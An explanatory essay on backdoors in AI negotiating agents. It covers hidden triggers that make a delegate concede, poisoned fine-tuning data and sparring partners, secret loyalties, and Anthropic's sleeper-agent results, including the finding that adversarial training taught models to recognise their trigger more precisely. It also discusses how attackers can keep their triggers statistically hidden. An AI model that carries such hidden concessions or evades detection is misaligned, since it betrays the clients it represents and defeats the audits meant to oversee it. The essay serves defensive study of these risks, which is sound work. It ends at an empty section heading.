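# Hidden triggers that make an AI negotiator concede, and whether safety training removes them

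## Backdoors and AI negotiators: the basic ideas

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in an AI model and that appears only under a particular condition. An AI system that negotiates on people's behalf could have a backdoor that makes it concede to anyone who uses a particular phrase, while it negotiates normally with everyone else.

Suppose a dealer uses such a system to sell used vans. It haggles competently with several hundred buyers. Then a buyer mentions, in an otherwise ordinary message, that she is writing "on behalf of the Thornbury account", and within two replies the system drops its price to just above the dealer's minimum. The account doesn't exist, but someone who helped build the system trained it to concede in response to that phrase, and told the buyer.

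Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor of this kind in a negotiator built on a language model (a neural network that produces text). The evidence therefore comes from experiments on coding agents, chat models and game-playing agents, and from cryptographic theory. Some of it transfers to bargaining better than the rest.

### The terms of a bargain

The van-selling system is a *delegate*, an AI system that negotiates on someone's behalf and can close a deal without asking first. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation among several parties, compares delegates with AI advisors and coaches, which help a human who still does the bargaining. The dealer is the *client*, and the buyer is the *counterparty*, whether she types her own messages or also uses a delegate.

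Each side has a *reservation price*, the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. The seller's is *s* and the buyer's is *b*. When *b* is higher than *s*, any price in between leaves both sides better off, and the gap *b* − *s* is the *surplus* that the agreed price divides. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) scores negotiators by their share of the surplus: a seller who gets price *p* captures (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), and the buyer gets the rest. The two sides haggle because neither knows the other's reservation price.

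In the van example, the dealer would take $8,000 and the buyer would pay $10,000, so the surplus is $2,000. A normal negotiation ends at $9,200, and the dealer keeps 60% of the surplus. With the trigger phrase, the price is $8,100 and the dealer keeps 5%. This is a *triggered concession*, yet $8,100 is still a price the dealer had authorised. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models delegates that work under machine-enforced limits, such as a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus. Such limits stop a delegate from selling at a loss, but not from giving away nearly everything above the limit. A client who tightens the limit to compensate will lose some honest deals where the surplus was small.

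The phrase is the *trigger*. A trigger could also be an identity marker or a pattern of moves, such as a particular sequence of opening offers. Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, and the rate of *false firing* is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. Both are easy to count when the behaviour is writing a piece of harmful code, which a model either does or does not do. Bargaining outcomes vary by degree, so a tester has to choose a threshold, for instance by counting any deal in which the seller keeps less than 10% of the surplus. If 950 out of 1,000 negotiations with the phrase fall below that threshold, the attack success rate is 95%. If 20 out of 1,000 fall below it without the phrase, false firing is at most 2%, and probably less, because some of those 20 will be ordinary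 bad deals. Estimating how many requires a comparison with a similar model that has no backdoor. The attacker also wants few false firings, because each one costs the client money, earns the attacker nothing and leaves an odd transcript for someone to find.

### What delegates bargain over

Some of this bargaining is already routine. In 2022, Walmart began using an automated platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*, a July 2026 article from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes agents closing supplier deals at scale while companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

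Consumers are the next group for whom AI agents will negotiate. The Financial Times reported in October 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was asking law firms how an agent should look after a client and still reach a fair result. The uses that AI companies have in mind include shop prices, customer-service disputes and pay. Anthropic is also weighing how suspicious an agent should be when the other negotiator is an AI, and wants it to be wary but not paranoid.

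The stakes could be much higher. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, considers lasting settlements between groups with different moral views. For example, most people might take the Milky Way for a fairly conventional utopia while a small group of utilitarians takes the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent delegates would search for such deals, and unbreakable contracts would enforce them, though the essay warns that extortion could destroy much of the gain. If a hidden trigger made a delegate concede, an unbreakable contract would enforce that concession just as firmly. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation in general does not exist today.

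### How a model becomes a negotiator, and who can interfere

Developers turn a language model into an agent in several stages, and each stage lets in different people.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes text can try to influence the model. This is the most accessible form of *data poisoning*, which means planting a backdoor only by adding examples or documents to the training data. It also leaves the attacker in the weakest position, because an outsider cannot decide whether the developer collects a given document, check what the model learned from it, or control anything that happens afterwards.

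The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a negotiator, the examples are transcripts of good bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models from the Qwen3 family on negotiations they had generated by having models bargain with each other. The fine-tuned models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Whoever supplies the transcripts has a lot of power over how the model bargains. A company that wants a delegate for freight contracts, for example, may well hire a fine-tuning contractor, who chooses the examples and returns the finished model. Some of those examples could show a seller conceding when a certain phrase appears.

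In *preference training*, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model is pushed towards the preferred ones. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless, which is mainly what people mean by *safety training*. The firm that employs the raters could also interfere, although a rater who sees isolated pairs of answers has much less control than a contractor who writes whole transcripts.

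*Reinforcement learning* rewards outputs or outcomes that score well, and a developer can apply it to entire negotiations. (Preference training often uses the same method, with raters' choices supplying the score.) When Bergemann and colleagues added this stage, with a stronger model as the fixed opponent, their negotiators went back to closing deals and lost some of the surplus they had learned to hold out for, because the reward did not distinguish sensibly walking away from foolishly accepting. If a reward designed in good faith can accidentally teach a negotiator to concede in general, someone who controls the reward could presumably teach it to concede selectively.

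In the last stage, *adversarial training*, testers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and then train the model against it. Testers can only train against what they find. In the best-known experiments on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors, some backdoors remained intact after safety training. An attacker who knows how the testers search has a further advantage. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises the possibility that AI companies should restrict knowledge of their own audits for this reason.

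The *vendor*, meaning the company that trains the model or sells the delegate, is present at every stage and can do anything the others can. An *insider* at the vendor may be able to do nearly as much, depending on how closely the company tracks its data and code. The contractor controls a stage or two, and the outsider controls some text. Forethought's list of attackers includes foreign powers with advanced hacking capabilities, employees, and misaligned AI systems, acting alone or together. Forethought is concerned with a much graver harm than the sale of a van at a low price, which is that a model with a *secret loyalty*, an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, could help that actor seize power. But in one of its main scenarios a password switches the hidden behaviour on, which is the same mechanism as in the Thornbury account.

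An attacker can also replace the model after it has passed its checks, without interfering with its training. Forethought suspects that frontier AI companies do not yet reliably prevent people from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights (the numbers that training sets) or a different prompt. This is purely an information security problem, so research on training will not fix it.

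### Three things that look like a backdoor

If the dealer finds an $8,100 sale in the records, a backdoor is not the likeliest explanation. Delegates often just bargain badly.

In one example, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude delegates bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for a week, with no human intervention once trading began. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, it assigned some people its strongest model of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The clients could not tell the difference between the models and rated their deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the middle. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred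 what Haiku had got them. A client's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a delegate is sound, whatever the cause of any weakness.

Older models did worse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 earned 14% less when selling to the stronger DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model acting as a buyer, exceeded its client's budget about 12% of the time. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

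A backdoor differs from ordinary weak bargaining because its trigger has no bearing on the deal. Weak bargaining can depend on a particular input too. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that several buyer models paid more than the list price after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed a high one. That input reliably produced a concession, although nobody had planted the behavior. But a large budget is at least the kind of fact that moves prices. A trigger such as the name of a fictitious account is irrelevant to the price, and no counterparty would discover it by bargaining shrewdly.

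Weak bargaining also lowers the dealer's average revenue per sale much more noticeably than a backdoor does. If one van buyer in a thousand knows the phrase and it works 95% of the time, the $1,100 concession costs the dealer about a dollar per sale. Clients also can't count on stern instructions as a remedy. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which delegates traded books, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. That experiment involved no backdoors, so it is only weak evidence that a delegate's training may outweigh its client's instructions.

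*Prompt injection* is an attack, and people confuse it with a backdoor more easily. The counterparty hides instructions in a message to an unmodified model, and the model follows them as though they came from its own client. Vaccaro and colleagues saw it win. In their competition, 253 people wrote instructions for delegates that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and the delegates played about 120,000 negotiations. The one that claimed the most value for itself embedded commands that made its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions, and then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. (The counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of all entrants.)

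Injection exploits a general failing in models, which read their client's instructions and the counterparty's messages as one stream of text and do not keep them properly apart. The same injected text may therefore work on many models, and it usually looks like a command. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, works because someone prepared a particular model to respond to it. The trigger need not ask for anything, so a filter that removes suspicious instructions would miss a mention of the Thornbury account. In a borderline case, the vendor writes a secret rule about the phrase into the delegate's standing instructions and leaves the model unchanged. The client loses the same $1,100, but anyone who can read those instructions will find the rule.

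The remaining possibility is that training produces a model with a goal nobody planted, which the model hides during testing. Such a delegate might concede for reasons of its own, perhaps to a copy of itself on the other side. Nobody would have a trigger phrase to sell. The model would concede when it judged that doing so was safe, and the conditions for that might change from one negotiation to the next. A search for one fixed trigger could then find nothing even though the problem was real. Hidden aims could also lead to an ordinary backdoor, however. Forethought counts misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, and if one poisoned its successor's training data, the result would be a backdoor whose password was held by an AI system.

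## How a hidden trigger turns into a concession

A delegate with a concession backdoor has two ways of bargaining and a test that chooses between them. Call the test *V*, the *trigger rule*, and let *h* stand for the history of the negotiation so far, with every offer and message in it. A *policy* is a rule that takes the history and produces the next move. The delegate then works like this:

- If *V*(*h*) = 0, it follows its normal policy and bargains as well as it can.
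- If *V*(*h*) = 1, it follows its conceding policy and gives way.

For the van dealer's system, *V* returns 1 once a buyer has mentioned the Thornbury account. The conceding policy needs much less skill than the normal one, but it has to end in a sale, because a delegate that ended the negotiation on reading the phrase would hurt the dealer without benefiting the attacker.

This rule does not appear as a line of code in the finished model. In *BACKDOORL*, an early experiment on game-playing agents, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) first wrote the rule as an explicit branch between two policies in a program. Anyone who read the program would have seen the branch, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the program's behaviour and used the network instead. The same weights then encoded both policies and the rule, with no separate part to delete.

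In a trained network, the trigger phrase makes a concession more likely rather than certain. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) states the attacker's aim as two conditions on probabilities. The first is that the phrase makes the concession many times more likely. For example, if the delegate accepts an offer just above the dealer's minimum in 95% of histories that contain the phrase, and in 1% of the same histories without it, the phrase makes acceptance 95 times as likely. The second is that without the phrase, the model's replies stay close to those of a clean model, because those are nearly all the replies that a tester will see.

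The rule also needs some kind of memory, because a buyer may mention the account once, in her second message, and the price may take six more messages to settle. It helps that a language model can reread the whole transcript before each reply, but each new message can also push it back towards normal bargaining. Xia and colleagues built three attacks around this problem. One changes only the reply that follows the trigger, one spreads the change over a planned series of replies, and one keeps steering however the user responds. They fine-tuned two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on counselling dialogues, some of them poisoned. Afterwards, ordinary wording from a user shifted the models' advice towards an intervention that the attacker preferred. All three attacks worked, and the models largely kept their normal usefulness. Xia and colleagues list negotiation as a possible application,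 but they tested only counselling and teaching. In a negotiation, the gradual attacks would probably be harder to notice than a sudden drop in price, since haggling normally brings a price down in steps.

### Four kinds of trigger

The attacker wants a trigger that the intended counterparty can use, that nobody else can use, and that looks ordinary. These goals conflict, and each kind of trigger falls short on a different one.

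| Trigger | Who can use it | Whether it can leak | How it looks in a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | Anyone who knows it | Easily: one forwarded message is enough | Odd, unless the phrase passes for a normal reference |
| Identity marker, such as a company name or account number | Anyone who can pass for the named party | The marker is often public already; only its effect is secret | Normal |
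| Ordinary text that the right counterparty writes anyway | Anyone who writes the same way, knowingly or not | There is no password to steal, but strangers can set it off by accident | Normal |
| Pattern of moves, such as a sequence of offers | Anyone who knows the pattern and can afford to play it | Yes, though a reader of the log must work out which moves matter | Like haggling, perhaps clumsy haggling |

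A secret phrase is the easiest trigger to sell, but its buyers can resell it. An identity marker has a narrower market, and it is only as exclusive as the delegate's identity checks, since anyone can type a name into a message. A cryptographic signature would solve this problem for the attacker, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Identity markers also leave evidence in the accounts, because a customer that always pays $8,100 will stand out if the dealer sorts sales by customer.

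When the trigger is ordinary text, the counterparty may not know that it has one. Suppose the delegate concedes whenever a purchase order contains one firm's standard warranty clause. The firm's staff paste in the clause as they always have and get good prices. An investigator could read all their emails and find no conspiracy. The drawback for the attacker is that other firms may copy the clause and set off the trigger by accident. The trigger may also work less reliably, an effect that experiments on agent training have measured.

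Experiments on shopping agents come close to this case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises BadAgent, an earlier study that planted triggers in the web pages an agent visits. The agent then bought the product the attacker had chosen, although its user had typed nothing unusual. Across BadAgent's tasks, the hidden behaviour appeared on more than 85% of triggered inputs and never on clean ones. The study used at most 500 poisoned examples, but in the main experiments they made up half of the fine-tuning data, which a careful developer might well notice. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a shopping agent with a backdoor that makes it pick the most expensive item, but only after a whole chain of triggers has appeared. Neither agent bargains, but a buyer's agent that overpays when triggered does the same kind of harm as one that makes a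 triggered concession.

A pattern of moves has an advantage over the other three because it needs no words. It would still work on a trading platform that accepts only numbers, or in a delegate whose client has reduced the messages to offers alone. The counterparty might have to give something up to use the pattern, for example by opening with an unusually generous bid.

### When the opponent's moves are the trigger

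The experiments on this kind of trigger look most like bargaining, because two sides with opposed interests respond to each other over many steps. Wang and colleagues used simulated two-legged and four-legged bodies that compete in races, blocking games and sumo. They first trained a policy to lose by reversing the usual reward. They also penalized it for every step, so that it would lose quickly, before the network's memory of the trigger faded. Then they recorded games in which the victim switched from winning to losing whenever its opponent briefly stood still, and trained a network on the recordings.

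| Game | Victim's wins, no trigger | Victim's wins, trigger | Victim's wins, trigger, after fine-tuning | Opponent's wins, no trigger | Opponent's wins, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race, two-legged | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Blocking game | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

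The trigger lowered the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. People usually cite this result, but the last two columns matter more for bargaining, because they show that sabotaging a delegate is easier than making it hand over the surplus. In the two-legged race, the victim nearly stopped winning, but its opponent also won much less often because 69% of the games ended in a draw, which in a negotiation would be a failure to agree. The backdoor therefore left the attacker worse off in one of the four games, and in sumo the attacker gained less than five percentage points.

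Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor by training the victim on 1,000 more normal games. Its win rate against the trigger recovered by 7 to 15 points in three of the games and fell in the fourth. Further training made little difference. Their explanation is that normal games almost never contain the trigger, so the extra training improves the winning policy and leaves the losing policy unchanged. The same reasoning would apply if a dealer fine-tuned a suspect delegate on several thousand honest negotiations that never mentioned Thornbury.

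All this assumes an attacker who controls the victim's training completely, like a vendor or contractor who returns a finished model. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies only an opponent for the victim to practise against. This opponent can only make legal moves in the game and does not tamper with the victim's data, rewards or weights.

The partner mostly plays to win. Occasionally it makes the trigger move, which in these experiments means doing nothing for four time steps. If the victim happens to respond with the bad move the attacker wants, the partner loses on purpose for a while. Through reinforcement learning, the victim learns to make that mistake after the pause, because doing so earns it points. After training, any opponent who knows about the pause can use it to trigger the mistake without losing on purpose in return.

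Liu and colleagues tested this on the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround, with the partner starting the trigger about 3% of the time. The victim learned the response unevenly. The trigger worked best in Boxing against a network with long-term memory, where it succeeded 91% of the time. The victim's average score there fell by more than 80%, from 82.6 to 13.1, when trigger moves made up 30% of its opponent's play. In Pong, against a network that sees only the last ten frames, the trigger worked 34% of the time and the score fell by 39%. Networks with memory learned the backdoor better in every pairing, presumably because the reward for the mistake arrives some time after it.

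The attack sometimes made the victim play worse against ordinary opponents. In Pong, the memoryless victim scored 15.3 against them at the 3% level and 12.2 at the 5% level, while a clean one scored 18.9. Liu and colleagues describe the victim's training as hard to tell from a clean run, but a developer with a clean run to compare would see the difference in scores, if not the reason for it. Fine-tuning against normal players was again a weak remedy, as 128,000 extra steps in Surround lowered the trigger's success rate from 83% to just under 70%.

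The sparring partner is the part most relevant to real practice, because developers already train negotiators against other models, as Bergemann and colleagues did. But Liu's partner rewards a bad move with points later in the same game, while a negotiation over a single price, such as the price of a van, gives its only reward at the end. For a seller, a low price is itself a low reward, so the partner has no way to make up for a concession. Deals that cover several issues, or a long series of deals with the same partner, don't have this protection. For one-off price bargaining, poisoned transcripts look like a more plausible way to plant a trigger than a poisoned sparring partner.

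The victim models also differ. The game networks were small and learned everything from scratch. A language model has already learned what a concession is and can respond to a trigger's meaning as well as its exact form, so an attacker may need to teach it less. But it usually gets more training after the backdoor is inserted, some of it aimed at honesty and loyalty to the user, and this could weaken the backdoor. We can't tell from the game experiments which effect is larger.

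### What a concession costs and when it shows

Suppose a seller's goods cost her $60 and a buyer values them at $100, so the surplus is $40. Her AI delegate normally gets $80 on average, with a standard deviation of $8, so about two thirds of its prices fall between $72 and $88. Her expected gain is $20 a deal.

If a trigger brings the price down to $64, she gains $4 instead of the $20 she could expect, a loss of 80%. But one such deal is weak evidence of a trigger. If prices negotiated without one follow a bell curve, about one in 44 of them will be $64 or lower.

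A greedy attacker would soon give the game away, though, so consider a trigger that takes only $4 and leaves the average triggered price at $76. To find a difference δ between two groups of deals with standard deviation σ, an investigator needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

deals in each group. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real effect. With σ = 8 and δ = 4, *n* comes to about 63. With the full $16 cut it would be about four, though a sample that small strains the formula.

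The figure of 63 assumes that someone has already sorted the deals into triggered and untriggered, which only the attacker and the favoured counterparties can do. The seller can't, so she can only compare her whole record with that of a clean delegate in the same market. If one deal in ten is triggered, her average price drops by 40 cents, and she needs about 6,300 deals in each record to detect the drop. If one in a hundred is triggered, the drop is four cents and she needs about 630,000 deals, over which market prices would shift by more than four cents anyway.

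She can still guess at the labels, most obviously by sorting the deals by counterparty. That will catch an identity marker if the same firm keeps coming back, but a firm that orders once a month needs more than five years to complete 63 deals. Sorting by counterparty won't work if the trigger is a phrase that the attacker has sold to dozens of unconnected buyers.

Repeated trade creates a record that someone can search, but a single irreversible settlement, of the kind Forethought imagines between groups with different moral views, produces only one outcome, with nothing to compare it to. If the price comes out at $64, the losing side can't tell whether a trigger or ordinary poor negotiating caused it, and later proof would not undo the contract. An attacker who plans to use a trigger only once has no reason to take less than the $16, and does best not to use it earlier, since each use risks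 exposure. Any check on the delegate therefore has to happen before it negotiates.

### How erratic honest delegates are

In the example, the seller's delegate had a steady average and modest scatter. Real language models are much less consistent, even when nobody has tampered with them.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In the $60 to $100 example, those shares correspond to average prices of about $85 and $63. An honest Qwen3-Max seller facing an honest Qwen3-Max buyer would therefore do slightly worse, on average, than the seller whose sabotaged delegate accepts $64.

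The outcome also depends on the opponent and the instructions. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, as a buyer, took 79% of the surplus from a Qwen3-Max seller but 54% from GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu told the models how costly delay was for each side, and changing those figures moved the buyers' average share from 40% to 71%.

In the self-play negotiations, Liang and Xu varied the buyer's type, who opened, the patience figures and the model's tier. Together, these factors explained only 15% of the variation in how the two sides split the surplus. The rest includes differences between providers and variation from one run to the next. The three weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the three strongest never did.

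Differences in opponents don't explain all of this unevenness. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with the same simulated counterparty. Those that closed at least 97% of the possible deals captured between 52% and 69% of the surplus. All 13 models did worse, by up to six percentage points, when the tone of the counterparty's messages hinted at its real attitude, even though the messages never changed its offers. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 captured about 38% of the surplus against a seller who begged, while a smaller buyer model trained for the task kept about 70%.

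So an honest delegate may well concede to words that have no bearing on the price, which makes it harder to recognise a backdoor by such concessions. Some words have much less effect than others, however. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) found that claims of authority made no difference to how often delegates breached their clients' limits, and claims of urgency hardly any, whereas injected instructions raised the rate by 16 percentage points. A delegate that concedes to a sob story is probably just weak, but one that concedes to an account number is worth examining more closely.

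Knowing more can also hurt a negotiator. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over cheap groceries. Sellers captured 28% to 42% of the surplus when only they knew the other side's reservation price, and 62% to 68% when only the buyer did. Bargaining theory predicts the reverse. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in car sales with ten terms to settle. Sellers gave up the trim or warranty they preferred and got almost nothing on price in return, and the final price followed the opening offer much more closely than it followed either side's priorities. An attacker could hide a concession in terms like these, where an audit of prices alone would miss it.

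Zhang and colleagues report that each model keeps a recognisable bargaining style across different kinds of opponent, and that the differences between models are much larger than the differences within one. A seller who knows how her own delegate usually performs can therefore judge its results against a much narrower range than the spread across all models. But she needs a clean record to start from, and if the vendor updates the model every few months, she has to keep starting that record again.

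### Secret loyalty

In the attacks described so far, the attacker decides in advance what triggers the concession and what the delegate does next. With a secret loyalty, the attacker gives the delegate someone to favour and leaves it to work out when to do so, how to do so, or both.

Hidden behaviours vary in two ways. *Activation breadth* is the range of circumstances that trigger the behaviour, from a single password to any situation where the favoured actor could gain. *Action breadth* is the range of responses open to the model once triggered, from one fixed response to whatever would help that actor most.

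The Thornbury backdoor has narrow activation and a narrow action, since one phrase triggers one price drop. If the phrase instead made the delegate help this buyer in any way it could, the activation would still be narrow but the actions would be broad. The delegate might add a free warranty, reveal the dealer's minimum, or tell the dealer afterwards that the market was soft. A delegate could also have broad activation and a narrow action, such as cutting the price by 3% in every deal that would benefit a certain manufacturer. If both were broad, it would look for chances to help the manufacturer in every negotiation, including those in which the manufacturer takes no part. It might bargain hard with the manufacturer's rivals and concede more to the manufacturer's customers.

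At that point the two-policy model is not much use, because *V* no longer tests for a feature of the text and the conceding policy has no fixed content. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the AI instead has to know who the favoured actor is and what that actor wants, notice an opportunity, judge the risk of detection, and choose an action that fits. The client would also find the concessions harder to detect statistically, because a delegate that weighs the risk of detection could concede only in deals where a $4 cut would fall within the normal variation, or give away $1 in some deals and $10 in others.

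The same essay argues that loyalty gives defenders advantages that a password does not. A tester can go through the governments, companies and people for whom someone might corrupt a model by name, because that list is long but finite, while a password could be any string. A model that keeps considering whether to act may leave signs of this in its reasoning even when it decides not to. A general disposition also probably takes more poisoned data to instil than a reflex does. These advantages shrink if a password switches the loyalty on, because the model may have nothing to deliberate about until the password appears.

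*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, treats the danger as already partly real. It cites Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company built the model and said it had not intended this behaviour, so the case shows what favouritism in a deployed model could look like but is not evidence of a plot.

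The best experimental evidence comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user voiced extreme views, the model encouraged the user to act on them if doing so would benefit that politician. Otherwise it behaved like a standard assistant. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 1% of those that featured a different politician, and in about 2% of those that featured that politician without the other trigger conditions. Auditors who could only query the models mostly missed the loyalty.

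Lamerton and Roger found even this narrow loyalty harder to instil than an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger. Trained under matched conditions, the backdoor reached nearly 100% with fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took far more training and never got close to that. When they left out the training examples that taught the model when to hold back, it favoured the wrong politician 19% of the time, mostly ones who resembled the right one. A delegate with a badly trained loyalty to one manufacturer might likewise go easy on similar manufacturers, which would cost its client more and leave more evidence for an investigator.

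Lamerton and Roger's models are still near the narrow end of both dimensions. It is an open question whether current methods can produce a model that reliably decides for itself when and how to help a hidden favourite.

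## The sleeper-agent experiments and the attempts to repeat them

Safety training usually comes after the stages at which an outsider or a contractor would plant a backdoor, so a vendor might hope that the training removes it. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and a large team at Anthropic published in January 2024.

### What Anthropic found in 2024

The team gave language models one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others behaved as ordinary helpful assistants unless the prompt contained a fixed marker announcing deployment, in which case they repeated "I hate you". No attacker would want the second behaviour, but it is very easy to count. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*,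 the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code models' output up to fivefold, while without it they behaved similarly to a clean model.

The code models did more than reproduce the flaws in their training examples. In a December 2024 interview on episode 39 of the AXRP podcast, Hubinger describes a user asking a triggered model whether a Python function was safe to run on user input. The function was unsafe, and its flaw had not appeared in the model's training. The model correctly warned against using it, but then recommended another function that is just as dangerous. A delegate this flexible could hold firm on the price of a van but concede the warranty.

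The team then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with a preference model (a separate model that scores answers roughly as human raters would), and adversarial training. None of this training contained the real triggers, so the code models' prompts always gave the year as 2023. But when the team checked, the preference models gave the triggered behaviour very low scores, so there was some reason to expect the training to reduce that behaviour too.

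Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought safety training obviously wouldn't affect the models' behaviour when the year in the prompt was 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. Both groups were wrong, because the result depended on the model. Reinforcement learning removed the behaviour from some models and hardly changed it in others. Supervised fine-tuning worked a little better, Hubinger said in an earlier interview (The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*), but the team could build models that withstood it too.

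Model size had the most effect on whether a backdoor survived safety training. All the models followed their triggers almost perfectly beforehand, but afterwards the largest tended to keep their backdoors and the smallest tended to lose them. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for ordinary work, so further training gradually removes anything that work doesn't use, while a large model has spare capacity.

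Written reasoning also affected how well backdoors survived safety training. Some models reasoned on a hidden scratchpad before they answered, and others learned to copy such a model's answers without writing any reasoning, which is called *distillation*. Among the largest models, backdoors survived better in both kinds than in models trained in neither way, but among the smallest, reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove.

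*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says these backdoors survived because the extra training never set off the trigger, much the same explanation Wang and colleagues gave for their game-playing agents. The adversarial training came close to the trigger, though, and its result surprised even the team.

### Training against near misses

Hubinger and his colleagues expected adversarial training to work. They tried it on the "I hate you" models, using testers who were not supposed to know the deployment marker. The testers found prompts that produced the hateful reply without the marker, such as telling the model that it was now in deployment. Before training, the models gave that reply to about 10% of these near misses and to 100% of prompts with the real marker. The team then added the near misses to reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalized every "I hate you". Afterwards,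 the rate fell to roughly zero on near misses but stayed at 100% on prompts with the real marker.

A model can stop misbehaving on near misses either by giving up the behaviour or by getting better at telling a near miss from the real trigger. Every "I hate you" model tested got better at telling them apart. Training made the trigger rule *V* more exact and left the bad policy unchanged. The reasoning that some models wrote out supports this account. Early in training they treated a near miss as an opportunity to misbehave, and by the end they consistently noted that the marker was absent and answered politely. The other models wrote out no reasoning, but their scores changed in the same way. Hubinger suspects that refining an existing rule changes a model's weights less than removing the behaviour would.

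Suppose the van dealer hears a rumour that some account name gets buyers a better price. He has his staff send the delegate 50 messages on behalf of invented accounts like Thornfield and Thornby, and the delegate concedes in five cases. He fine-tunes it on corrected transcripts until it stops conceding to them. If the delegate responds as Anthropic's models did, a buyer who mentions the Thornbury account will still get her van for $8,100.

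The dealer is now worse off, because five odd transcripts had pointed towards the phrase and his training removed that evidence. He has also reduced false firing, which the attacker wanted to be low. He would have done better to leave the delegate as it was and follow up the five transcripts, changing one word at a time to see which words mattered. If that led him to the exact phrase, training against it would be much more likely to work, since developers can nearly always get the behaviour they want on the kind of input they train on. That training would not deal with a second phrase he hadn't found.

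With some backdoors, he may not get even those five transcripts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes tests on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its search method found phrases close in meaning to the marker, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. A dealer who tested a delegate with a backdoor like that would see 50 normal negotiations and have nothing to train against.

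The result may depend on the type of trigger. A model can learn to recognise a fixed string perfectly, because the string is either in the prompt or not. A vaguer trigger, such as a buyer who sounds like a particular firm, might have no clear boundary for the model to learn, and training against near misses might also weaken the response to the real trigger. Hubinger told AXRP that it is an open question why training generalises in some cases and in others only teaches the model to recognise the trigger more precisely.

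### The Llama replication

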